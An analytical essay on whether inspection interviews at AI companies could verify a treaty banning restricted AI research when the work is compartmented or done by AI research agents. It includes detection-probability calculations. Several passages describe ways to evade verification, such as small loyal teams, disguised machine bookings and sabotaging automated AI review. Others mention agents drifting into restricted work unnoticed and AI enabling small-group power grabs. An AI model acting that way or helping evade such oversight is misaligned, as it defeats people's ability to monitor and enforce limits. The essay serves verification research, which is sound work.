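# What AI company staff can tell inspectors when research is compartmented or done by AI agents

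## What inspection interviews are for and what an interviewee may not know

In an inspection interview, an inspector from the body that checks compliance with an agreement questions someone who works at a place the agreement covers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to an arms control precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors an explicit right to interview a facility's personnel. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would extend the practice to the staff of AI companies, who would answer questions about their own and their colleagues' research.

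Nobody has held such an interview yet, because there is no AI treaty to hold it under. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The existing arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent assessments of their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", as the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes. Those evaluators would come in at the company's invitation, while a treaty inspector has the harder job of looking for work that the company may be hiding.

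### Why an agreement might restrict research as well as chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published a complete draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does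 not restrict smaller ones.

Chips suit this kind of control because they are expensive, few factories can make them, and inspectors can count them. But developers need fewer of them every year for the same result. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold per year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it in a run that needs no approval. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need few chips from the start. So the draft also restricts research, a step its authors call controversial and normally a bad idea.

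How long even a pause built into the hardware could last depends partly on how fast research makes training more efficient. One group of researchers has proposed halting the production of chips that can train new models. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, members of the group write that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as the pace of gains in training efficiency.

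Inspectors could catch only part of the research by monitoring the chips on which people try out new ideas. Scher reports that a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that about half of them took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in big ones, so researchers usually have to test the promising ones again at scale, where chip monitoring is more likely to detect the work. But the early work could happen on hardware that nobody counts, and the evidence of it would then be mostly in notes, code and people's memories.

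Inspectors would also have difficulty telling restricted research from lawful work. From here on, restricted research means AI research that an international agreement forbids. Article VIII of the draft covers training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It forbids some of this work outright and puts the rest under monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities. An AI company could also keep running its existing models. Inspectors who visit a declared organisation, meaning one they know about and can monitor, would therefore meet many skilled people doing lawful work on AI. They would have to establish whether some of that work also serves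 a forbidden project, which can depend as much on the work's purpose as on what it looks like.

### The interview provision

Article IX of the draft names three possible ways to verify the research ban: interviewing researchers, tracking where relevant researchers are employed, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Inspectors could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in adjacent areas. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, a division of the treaty's technical body would coordinate them, and the researcher's home state might oversee them to prevent misconduct. Another version of Article IX, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assigns the interviews to a body called the ISIA instead.

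Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedent, since its inspectors may interview operators when visiting to look for undeclared nuclear material. They think the number of people involved is manageable, at roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies.

Article IX itself contains no duty to answer and no penalty for a false answer. Having an official from her own government present may protect an interviewee from bullying, but it would also discourage her from saying anything that her government wants to hide. Article X offers someone in that position confidential reporting channels and asylum. The interview provision also covers only researchers, although an accountant or a data-centre technician might have seen something useful. Scher's later paper, which catalogues 28 candidate mechanisms, widens the group to "researchers and relevant officials".

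### What an interview can yield

The most valuable result of an interview is that the interviewee deliberately tells the inspector about a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assigns deliberate disclosure to whistleblowers and treats interviews as a way to learn what people reveal unintentionally. In practice, whistleblowing and interviews overlap. A government or company can stop its staff from contacting inspectors, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting around this with regular semi-structured interviews, which follow set topics but allow follow-up questions. If everyone has a private appointment with an inspector, attending one doesn't draw attention.

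An interviewee can also reveal undeclared work by accident, as when an engineer chatting about a hard month mentions an experiment missing from the company's declarations. Two accounts may also conflict, for example if members of one team disagree about what the team was doing in March. Baker and colleagues allow that interviewees could agree on a false story beforehand, but think they may struggle to tell it convincingly.

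Finally, an interview can lead inspectors to a record or another person. The interviewee does not know what the storage was for, but she knows who ordered it. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors audit documents and perhaps review code on the same visits, so they could follow up such a lead quickly. These leads may matter more than they seem to, because an interviewer's hunch would hardly be enough to justify searching a suspected site. Article X allows such a search only on credible information and with the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, on which both the United States and China would sit.

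How much of this inspectors learn depends on how freely they can ask questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, value interviews for their flexibility, since an interviewer can ask about a loosely worded promise that no technical device could check. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance, to protect trade and state secrets. But people tend to let things slip or point to other leads when they talk freely about their work, and a list of approved questions gives them less chance to do so.

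### Four reasons for a denial

Suppose an inspector asks an engineer whether her company is doing restricted research, and she says she knows of none. There may be none, or she may know of some and be lying. She may be honestly ignorant, meaning that restricted research is going on and she truthfully says she doesn't know of it. Or she may be wilfully blind, a concept also used in criminal law, meaning that she believes it is probably going on and has deliberately avoided confirming it.

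| Reason for the denial | Is restricted research going on? | What the interviewee believes | What a perfect lie detector would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | No | There is none | Truthful |
| Lie | Yes | There is some | Deceptive |
| Honest ignorance | Yes | There is none, or she has no view | Truthful |
| Wilful blindness | Yes | There probably is some | Truthful if the question is what she knows; deceptive if she also denies suspecting anything |

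An interviewer may be unable to tell an engineer who doesn't know that her company is breaking the law from an engineer at a company that obeys it, because both sincerely give the same answer. Even a perfect lie detector would test only whether someone believes what she says, so it couldn't reveal a violation she never knew about.

The existing arguments about lie detection therefore address only part of the problem. Scher notes that the CIA and the NSA require all their personnel to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. Baker and colleagues accept that a more reliable technology could make interviews more robust, but decline to recommend developing it because of the potential for abuse. A working detector would expose liars and, if interviewers asked the right question, the wilfully blind. It would not help when staff honestly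 don't know, and it might well make such ignorance more common, because a company that expects its staff to face a reliable detector has a new reason to keep information from them.

An engineer may also know her project thoroughly but mistakenly believe it is lawful. This is the easier problem, because Article IX has each country's agency explain the restricted categories to researchers, and an inspector can ask her to describe her work and then judge whether it is allowed.

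### How staff come not to know

Organisations have long used compartments to keep information from their own people. A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it for their work. Under the need-to-know principle, seniority or a security clearance does not entitle anyone to the information unless a task requires it. To be read in is to be formally admitted to the compartment. A person is witting if she knows that a restricted project exists and what it is for. Everybody else is unwitting, and that can include people who work on the project every day. Companies with trade secrets have ordinary reasons to use compartments, so finding one does not prove wrongdoing. But Baker and colleagues point out an obvious way to abuse one, in which the violator confines a violation to a small group of well-vetted people and keeps them under surveillance.

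Using research agents can also leave staff ignorant of their company's research. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, over many steps with limited human direction. If no colleague did the work and no one followed it closely, staff will not know about it even if nobody hid it. Scher expects that by the time an agreement enters into force, AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer people to know about the research, though they think some humans could remain as leaders, data-centre crews and overseers of the systems. A violator could combine the two methods by having a few people in a closed compartment direct many agents.

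"Not knowing about a project" can mean not knowing that it exists, what it contains, or what it is for. In an invented example, a company has promised to run its existing models and do no research on better training methods. Five of its researchers and a few dozen AI agents are secretly developing a cheaper way to train models, in a project called Heron.

- **That it exists.** An engineer who maintains the billing system has never heard of Heron.
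- **What it contains.** A technician who allocates chips sees Heron book the same machines every night. He knows that there is such a project, but not what it runs.
- **What it is for.** A programmer writes a faster routine for moving data between chips. Her manager has told her that customers will get quicker answers, which is true. She knows every line of the routine and has no idea that the Heron team asked for it.

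The technician, the programmer and the billing engineer can all truthfully say that they know of no restricted research. The technician could still point an inspector to a booking log, and the programmer could show her code, but the billing engineer has nothing to offer.

A manager who gives AI agents a goal and reads only a weekly summary knows that the project exists and what he wanted from it, but not what the agents did. If they strayed from a lawful goal into restricted work, there might be no one at the company who knows.

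A clean interview round, in which nobody reveals a violation, is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a violation would probably have come out. If fifty people know about a violation, inspectors can reasonably hope that one of them will confess, slip or contradict another. If five know and AI agents do the rest of the work, inspectors might interview hundreds of other staff and hear the same honest denials that they would hear at a company with nothing to hide. Can inspectors still learn anything from a clean round as compartments tighten and agents do more of the work?

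## Three views of what interviews will be worth

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements differ on how useful interviews will be. Some of their arguments suggest that interviews will lose much of their value, because AI will let a violator operate with very few people. Others suggest that interviews will stay useful, because some people will probably still have to know about a violation and inspectors can start asking questions without waiting for new technology. There is also a case for relying mainly on records and automated checks, with interviews in support.

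The same people often argue for more than one of these views. In one paragraph, Baker and colleagues give both the main reason to expect interviews to decline and the main reason to think they won't become useless. The field is also small, so agreement within it is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. For example, Aaron Scher is an author of several of the main papers, and Wasil and colleagues credit Mauricio Baker with the idea of using regular interviews to reach potential whistleblowers.

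Most of these writers have argued the point only briefly. Baker and colleagues discuss automation in one five-sentence paragraph of a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review. Scher describes interviews in three sentences of a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduces as "early work".

### Interviews lose much of their value

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself. Three use devices in or around AI chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work, which all rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. Developers of prominent AI models have credited hundreds of contributors or more, so a violation on that scale would have many potential witnesses. As AI systems take over the engineering, projects need fewer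 people, so there are fewer who might tell inspectors about a violation.

Automation would weaken all three people-based layers (whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources) at once, because they draw on the same shrinking group of people. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, so that if one fails the others still work. But an agreement that relied on these three might have less backup than it seemed to.

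A violator who needs only ten specialists can also pick the most loyal, whereas one who needs 300 has to take many of those who have the right skills, including some who might object. Baker and colleagues think the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, so a smaller project helps the violator on both counts. They think the success of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected, and ten people would presumably find it easier than 300 to agree on a story and stick to it.

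Wasil and colleagues had already named these tactics in 2024. Their table of ways to evade verification lists secrecy measures and keeping the organisation small as ways to evade detection through whistleblowers. They don't estimate how well either would work. At the time, keeping an organisation small meant getting less research done, but research agents would reduce that loss. For inspections of AI developers, which would include interviews, the table also lists doing the work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. Inspectors who interviewed everyone at the registered companies would then miss the people doing that work.

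Scher thinks a secret project might eventually need no human experts. Most AI research today requires both computing power and people with rare skills, but he argues that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, a project would need only the computing power. Its organisers could copy their AI researchers at will. The AI researchers would also be much harder to detect than human ones, especially if they were small models that run on consumer hardware.

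Scher makes this argument about secret data centres, which he considers the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, but it also matters for interviews. Inspectors who interview the world's experts have some chance of meeting one who worked on a secret project, turned down an offer from it, or lost a colleague to it. But if the project never needed experts, even interviewing all of them would not reveal it.

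Similar reasoning appears in work on other kinds of secret plan. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines what could go wrong when AI companies use their most advanced systems only internally. It argues that companies will have strong incentives to do this, because the systems could take over the work of AI researchers, their scarcest and most valuable staff. One risk it describes is that a small group could gain power without anybody noticing. Coups have usually needed many conspirators, any of whom could refuse or talk, but with AI a small group might manage one. A restricted research project is a much smaller undertaking than a coup, but AI would also reduce the number of people its organisers need.

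Stix and colleagues also recommend that companies give access to these internal systems only to staff who need it, possibly with security clearances. This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but it would leave fewer staff able to notice restricted research. But they also want each company to set up a board and a team to oversee internal use, whose members would be good people to interview.

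None of these arguments shows that the number of people who know would fall to zero. Scher's claim that a project would need only computing power is about the inputs to research. Someone would still have to want the research, obtain the chips and set the systems to work.

### Interviews keep a useful core

Even if AI systems do all the engineering, inspectors could still interview the leaders, data-centre crews and overseers whom Baker and colleagues expect to remain. Somebody has to decide to break the agreement, and their list of potential witnesses includes the senior executives, advisers and lower-level managers who discuss, order or coordinate a violation. These people would know about the violation, but they might also have the most to lose by talking. A data-centre technician has less reason to lie, but may know only that some machines are busy. Inspectors therefore may not find anyone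 who both knows about the violation and is likely to give it away.

The number of witnesses would also depend on where the violator hides the work. If a company secretly uses a declared data centre, the staff who manage the machines might notice. If it builds a secret one, it also needs construction workers, guards, chip and electricity suppliers, and people to handle contracts and payments. Baker and colleagues give the example of a violator that puts a data centre under water to hide it from satellites. The violator might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building underwater data centres, and someone at that company could talk.

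However, they are writing about projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Many new methods begin in small experiments that don't require a construction crew, so the support staff whom Baker and colleagues count on would be more likely to reveal a large-scale test than one of these experiments.

They also argue that defeating technical checks would take additional accomplices. If an agreement required devices that report what AI chips are doing, a violator trying to get around them might need people to find or design flaws in the hardware, tamper with chips, or slip an altered design into a chipmaking machine. One person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the process involves several layers of sign-off and physical tests for anomalies.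 There are also few specialists in attacking hardware. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report something.

Automation reduces the number of people a violator needs to do research, but good technical checks could increase the number it needs to hide it. I find this the most persuasive reason to keep interviewing people.

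However, most of these checks do not exist yet. AI systems that can do AI research could probably also look for hardware flaws, so people would be needed mainly for the physical tampering.

Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that AI systems could become witnesses. An agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove or skip this training, but some person would have to make that choice and would know about it. That might be only one person, and she might have made the choice long before the inspectors arrived.

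Recruitment could also produce witnesses as long as secret projects need experts. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is roughly right, most experts a secret project approached would refuse the job, and each of them would then be someone outside the compartment who knew that somebody was hiring. Scher and colleagues add that people inside a secret project may fear what they are building, which would give them a reason to report it.

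Baker and colleagues point out that even staff who are unaware of a violation may know things that contradict their employer's declarations. An inspector could ask an engineer to check what the company has declared about her work, or to describe the work so that the inspector can compare her account with the declaration. Baker and colleagues concede that this might fail if the company had compartmented its information well enough and every accomplice was loyal enough to lie.

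The case for interviews is strongest in the early years of an agreement. They are cheap and could begin at short notice, whereas Baker and colleagues think violators could probably get around the chip-based layers until researchers make substantial progress on the technology. Scher and Thiergart likewise find that the vast majority of the approaches they survey would first need years of research and development. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. But precedents are limited evidence, because, as Scher and colleagues write about their own draft treaty, they show that governments can put a mechanism into practice but don't guarantee that it will work.

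### Records and automated checks take on the main burden

Scher and colleagues also hold that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. Anyone who accepts this will want verification that misses very little. Interviews can't offer that, because an inspector has time for only some of the staff and some of the questions. Software could in principle check every line of code and every request to an AI model.

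Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms reflects this preference. He sorts the mechanisms into four groups by what they target, then ranks those within each group by priority after informally weighing their costs and benefits.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Highest priority |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing AI training for new methods |
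| Spread of dangerous AI systems, methods and data | 3 | Preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research |

Scher places interviews fourth among the mechanisms for finding covert projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering, and ahead of search warrants, lie detection and sting operations. He does not include them on his list for declared organisations. He concludes that the best methods there would be automated, such as code review and monitoring what people ask AI models to do and what the models produce. People would look at the material only when the software flagged something. In his conclusion, he says that interviews would be straightforward to implement.

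He argues that the same automation that makes interviews less useful could let inspectors check more of the research by monitoring chips, provided that the research happens on chips they can see. An AI system that does research on a monitored chip has to produce text and code there, and software can read all of it even if no employee does. Intensive monitoring of AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

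Scher also sees particular value in reviewing the training that developers do on monitored chips. A violator might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips but want to use it on a large cluster, which inspectors probably monitor. If inspectors find a relevant method that nobody had disclosed, they have evidence of restricted research without needing a witness. But the review would miss a method used only on hidden chips.

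*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, puts computing hardware at the centre of verification. They reason that chips are physical objects and so are easier to control than data or algorithms, and that a state cannot reliably know what another state's computers are doing unless that state cooperates. They design their proposals to work even if algorithms improve fast and developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require new monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can trust with secret data. Until such systems are ready, inspectors would need other methods, and interviews are among the few available.

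Automated checks also have a serious weakness because they cover only the code and chips that inspectors can access. Scher acknowledges much of this. Inspectors would have to make sure that the right review happens every time and that nobody has tricked or sabotaged the AI system doing it. Users could disguise restricted research as something else. AI companies already screen the use of their models for other reasons and could easily add AI research to the list, but they would find it hard to prove to an outsider that the screening covers everything. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would need to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters to be confident.

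Ordinary records have a similar problem, because a company that hands over its own meeting notes can leave some out. Scher places recordkeeping and disclosure on request tenth of his twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. He thinks companies would accept it more readily than they would accept resident auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence.

Interviews could support the other checks by revealing what is missing from a set of code and logs that looks complete. An engineer might mention a code repository that the inspectors have never seen, or a technician might know about a rack of unmonitored machines. Wasil and colleagues argue more generally for combining methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another.

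A secret compartment at an AI company is also hard to place in Scher's catalogue. He recommends automated monitoring for established AI companies, which he describes as generally law-abiding, and lists interviews as a tool against covert projects. A company like the one behind Heron is a declared organisation with a covert project inside it. Automated review of its declared code might miss that project, so inspectors would have good reason to use interviews there too.

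### Five questions of fact

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions of fact.

1. **How many people have to know about a violation?** Baker and colleagues contrast projects involving hundreds of people with a small, vetted group, but they don't say how small the group must be before a clean interview round tells inspectors almost nothing.
2. **How well have compartments held in the past?** A violator can benefit from a small group only if the group keeps its secret from everyone around it. If secret weapons programmes often leaked to colleagues, suppliers or family members, interviews look more promising.
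3. **What can staff see of the work of their colleagues and of research agents?** If engineers routinely read each other's code and the agents' logs, many of them could notice restricted research. If they see only summaries, there may be few witnesses even at a company that has made no effort to hide anything.
4. **Could a company keep its staff ignorant on purpose?** It would have to close off information without slowing its work too much, and without the new restrictions themselves making people suspicious.
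5. **How much can better questions and records recover?** Inspectors may be able to piece together a violation from people who each know a harmless-looking part of it. If they can't, interviews will depend on finding one of the few people who know the whole story.

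## How the value of a clean interview round depends on how many people know

Nobody has measured how likely interviews at an AI company would be to expose a violation, but a short calculation shows what that chance depends on and how quickly a clean round loses its value as fewer people know. It needs four numbers:

- *N*, the number of staff at the company
- *K*, the number of them who are witting
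- *n*, the number the inspectors interview
- *d*, the chance that a witting interviewee reveals something the inspectors recognise as a sign of a violation, whether she confesses, slips or contradicts a colleague

### From the number who know to the chance of detection

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 40 of whom know about a violation. Inspectors interview 50 staff chosen at random, and each interviewee who knows about the violation has a 30% chance of giving something away. These numbers are all made up, and the 30% has the least support.

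The inspectors have a 5% chance of picking any particular employee, so the chance that they miss all 40 people who know is about 0.95^40, or 13%. That leaves an 87% chance that they talk to at least one of them.

Talking to her isn't enough, because she may reveal nothing. The chance that the inspectors both pick a given witting employee and learn something from her is 5% × 30%, or 1.5%. In symbols this is *dn/N*. The secret survives the round only if the inspectors fail in this way with all *K* of them, so:

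chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *dn/N*)^*K*

(The formula is approximate because the inspectors don't interview anyone twice, so the odds change slightly with each pick.) For 40 witting people, this gives 1 − 0.985^40, or about 45%. The inspectors will very probably interview someone who knows, but more often than not they will learn nothing.

If only five people know, the inspectors have a 23% chance of interviewing at least one of them and about a 7% chance of detecting the violation. By cutting the number of people who know from 40 to five, the violator lowers the chance of detection about as much as if it had persuaded the inspectors to hold six interviews instead of 50.

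### What a clean round does to suspicion

Suppose the inspectors thought before the interviews that there was a 20% chance of a violation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives their suspicion after a clean round. If *s* is the suspicion they started with and *D* is the chance of detection, the new figure is:

*s*(1 − *D*) / (*s*(1 − *D*) + 1 − *s*)

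If 200 of 1,000 companies in this position are breaking the agreement, and 40 people at each violator know about it, the inspectors catch about 91 violators. They get clean rounds at the other 109 and at all 800 companies that are complying. So 109 of the 909 clean rounds come from violators, and a clean round lowers the probability that a company is breaking the agreement from 20% to 12%.

If only five people know at each violator, about 185 of the 200 violators will have a clean interview round. The probability that a company with a clean round is a violator then falls only to 185 in 985, or 19%, which is close to where it started. Inspectors who closed the case anyway would be treating a lack of evidence as proof of compliance. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, argues that organisations underestimate how many covert insiders they have because they make the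 same kind of mistake.

In practice the inspectors won't know *K*. Suppose they think that a violation, if there is one, is equally likely to involve 40 people or five. A clean round then lowers their suspicion to about 16%. It also raises the chance that a violation, if there is one, involves only five people from 50% to 63%. Another round of random interviews would be poorly suited to finding a violation that small.

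### Interviewing the people most likely to know

Inspectors can make up for a small *K* by choosing whom to interview. Suppose the 30 people who control the company's budgets and computing power include three of the five staff who know about the violation. If inspectors interview all 30, the violation stays hidden only if all three give nothing away, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The chance of detection rises to about 66%, and a clean round lowers suspicion to about 8%.

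That is better than the random sample's result when 40 people knew, and it took 20 fewer interviews. To do as well with a random sample when only five people know, the inspectors would need to interview about 640 of the 1,000 staff.

Most of this gain depends on guessing correctly who knows about the violation. If only one of the 30 knows, the chance of detection drops to 30%, and a clean round lowers suspicion only to 15%. If none of them knows, the inspectors learn nothing about this violation, though they may believe they have questioned everyone who matters. A violator could try to arrange this by booking the machines under the name of a lawful project. Someone would still have to set up the disguise, but that person might not be one of the 30.

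Inspectors could still miss a violation no matter which staff they chose to interview. Even if they interviewed all 1,000, they would have an 83% chance of detecting a violation that five people knew about, and a 30% chance if one person knew. If AI agents did the work and nobody knew, inspectors could detect the violation through interviews only if staff had noticed signs of it without understanding them.

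### Contributor lists as a guide to how many know

The contributor lists that AI companies publish with new models give a sense of *K* in practice. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three prominent models. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, 85 of them as core contributors. Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, including 222 core contributors, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for the Gemini family, including 712 core contributors.

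These figures are from 2023 and 2024, before research agents could do much of the work. More recent lists vary widely. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 core contributors, and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean company Upstage, lists 39 core contributors and only 52 people in all. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a coding model, lists the fewest core contributors, eight among 38 authors.

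The last column below uses the detection formula to give the chance that 50 random interviews at the invented company would expose a violation if as many staff knew about it as the model had core contributors.

| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors | Detection if *K* equalled the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | over 99% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 72% |
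| GLM-5 | 48 | over 110 | 52% |
| Solar Open 2 | 39 | 52 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 38 | over 100 | 44% |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | 8 | 38 | 11% |

The table doesn't prove that AI has shrunk research teams, because the newer lists mostly come from different companies, some of them much smaller, and each company decides for itself who counts as "core". Some recent lists are also still long. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) credits at least 100 people for a pair of OpenAI models without singling out a core, and the list in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is also very long.

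The lists may overstate how many people would know about a violation. They cover everything needed to build and release a model, whereas a project like Heron might develop only one training method. They also count people who worked openly, many of whom would be unwitting if the work were compartmented.

The lists may also understate the number of potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues point out that they probably leave out people who could report some violations, such as data-centre crews, product staff and suppliers' employees. Their GPT-4 count excludes Microsoft staff, who helped to design and manage the infrastructure on which OpenAI trained the model. Some potential witnesses don't work for the company. Twelve of the 52 people credited for Solar Open 2 list a university as their affiliation. Scher would have intelligence agencies interview both researchers and people close to them.

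Former staff add to the number of people who know about a project. In its papers, the Chinese company DeepSeek marks contributors who have left its team. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from September, marks at least two people whom *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) listed as current in June. If a secret project had the same turnover, the number of people who knew about it would keep growing even if the team stayed the same size, and some of them would no longer depend on the company for a salary. Inspectors who drew their sample from the current payroll would miss those who had left.

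For a restricted project built around one new method, a *K* between 5 and 50 seems more plausible than the hundreds on the older lists. Across that range, random interviews go from nearly useless to moderately good.

### Whether the secret would leak anyway

Inspectors might hope that a secret will come out by itself if they wait long enough. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how fast this happens. He assumed that each person in a conspiracy has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any given year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. For a group of constant size *K*, the chance of exposure within *t* years is then:

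1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*))

When *pK* is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−*ptK*), so doubling the number of people who know a secret raises the chance of exposure about as much as doubling the time.

Grimes estimated his leak rates from three American scandals. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, then calculated the lowest value of *p* consistent with this.

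| Case | People involved, by Grimes's estimate | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's collection of internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

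At the lowest rate, a group of about 2,500 could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. Over ten years, the limit is 1,257 people. Grimes was arguing against theories that would need hundreds of thousands of conspirators, such as a faked moon landing, and for those his conclusion is hard to dispute. A restricted research project involves far fewer people. Even at the highest of his three rates, 40 people would have about a 5% chance of exposure in five years, and five people would have less than 1%.

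Critics found several problems with the paper. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) showed, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that Grimes had used the wrong formula for groups whose size changes. In his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes fixed this in a *Correction* (2016), and his formula for groups of constant size had been right from the start.

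The weakness of the data matters more here. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases, that the numbers of people involved are guesswork, and that none is a small conspiracy of ten or 20 people. An inspector would most like to know about small conspiracies. Grimes used his lowest rate again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), without adding new cases.

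Hagen (2022) makes the fullest critique in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. He points out that Grimes counted everyone in an institution instead of only the people who knew. For PRISM, Grimes used the entire staff of the National Security Agency. He did this deliberately, to be generous to the conspirators, but it could make the leak rate far too low. In the FBI case, for example, he mentions that the hair-analysis part of the scandal involved 28 examiners. If only those 28 knew, the same method gives a rate of about 0.4% per person per year. Forty people would then have about a 55% chance of exposure within five years, instead of 5%.

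Hagen also identifies an error in the opposite direction. Grimes could only study secrets that came out, so if many others never did, his rates are too high. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it. Nobody can check this, because kept secrets can't be counted. I would not use his rates to predict how long a small AI project could stay hidden, because one reasonable change to the inputs changes the answer more than tenfold.

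Hagen cites the philosopher M. Dentith, who observed that the people who exposed these scandals hadn't taken part in them. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, reported misconduct by others that he had discovered while working in the FBI laboratory. For inspectors, *K* should therefore include everyone who has found out about a project as well as the people who run it.

Hagen also argues that one leak is often not enough. In 2006, AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but his allegation had little effect. Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 had more effect because he brought proof. An interviewee who tells the truth but has no documents might also fail to convince inspectors, so *d* counts only what they recognise as a sign of a violation.

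The invented 30% is more than 1,000 times Grimes's highest annual leak rate. His rate describes people nobody is questioning, while *d* describes someone alone with an inspector who has asked about the secret. A direct question should make disclosure much more likely, but no study shows that it has that large an effect, and 30% may be optimistic.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula treats *d* as if it had nothing to do with *K*, although a violator that needs few people can pick the most loyal. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) gives an idea of whom it would avoid. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in its sample acted for apparently moral reasons, so a violator would want people who think the project is right, or who at least don't mind. (The sample comes from lists of notable whistleblowers, and it can't show how many people with the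 same scruples kept quiet.)

If vetting lowered *d* from 30% to 10%, the random sample would have only a 2.5% chance of catching the five-person project. Interviewing all 30 people who control budgets and computing power would still have a 27% chance, and a clean round of those interviews would lower suspicion to 15%. The 10% figure is probably fairer for judging targeted interviews, because those senior people may also have the most to lose by talking.

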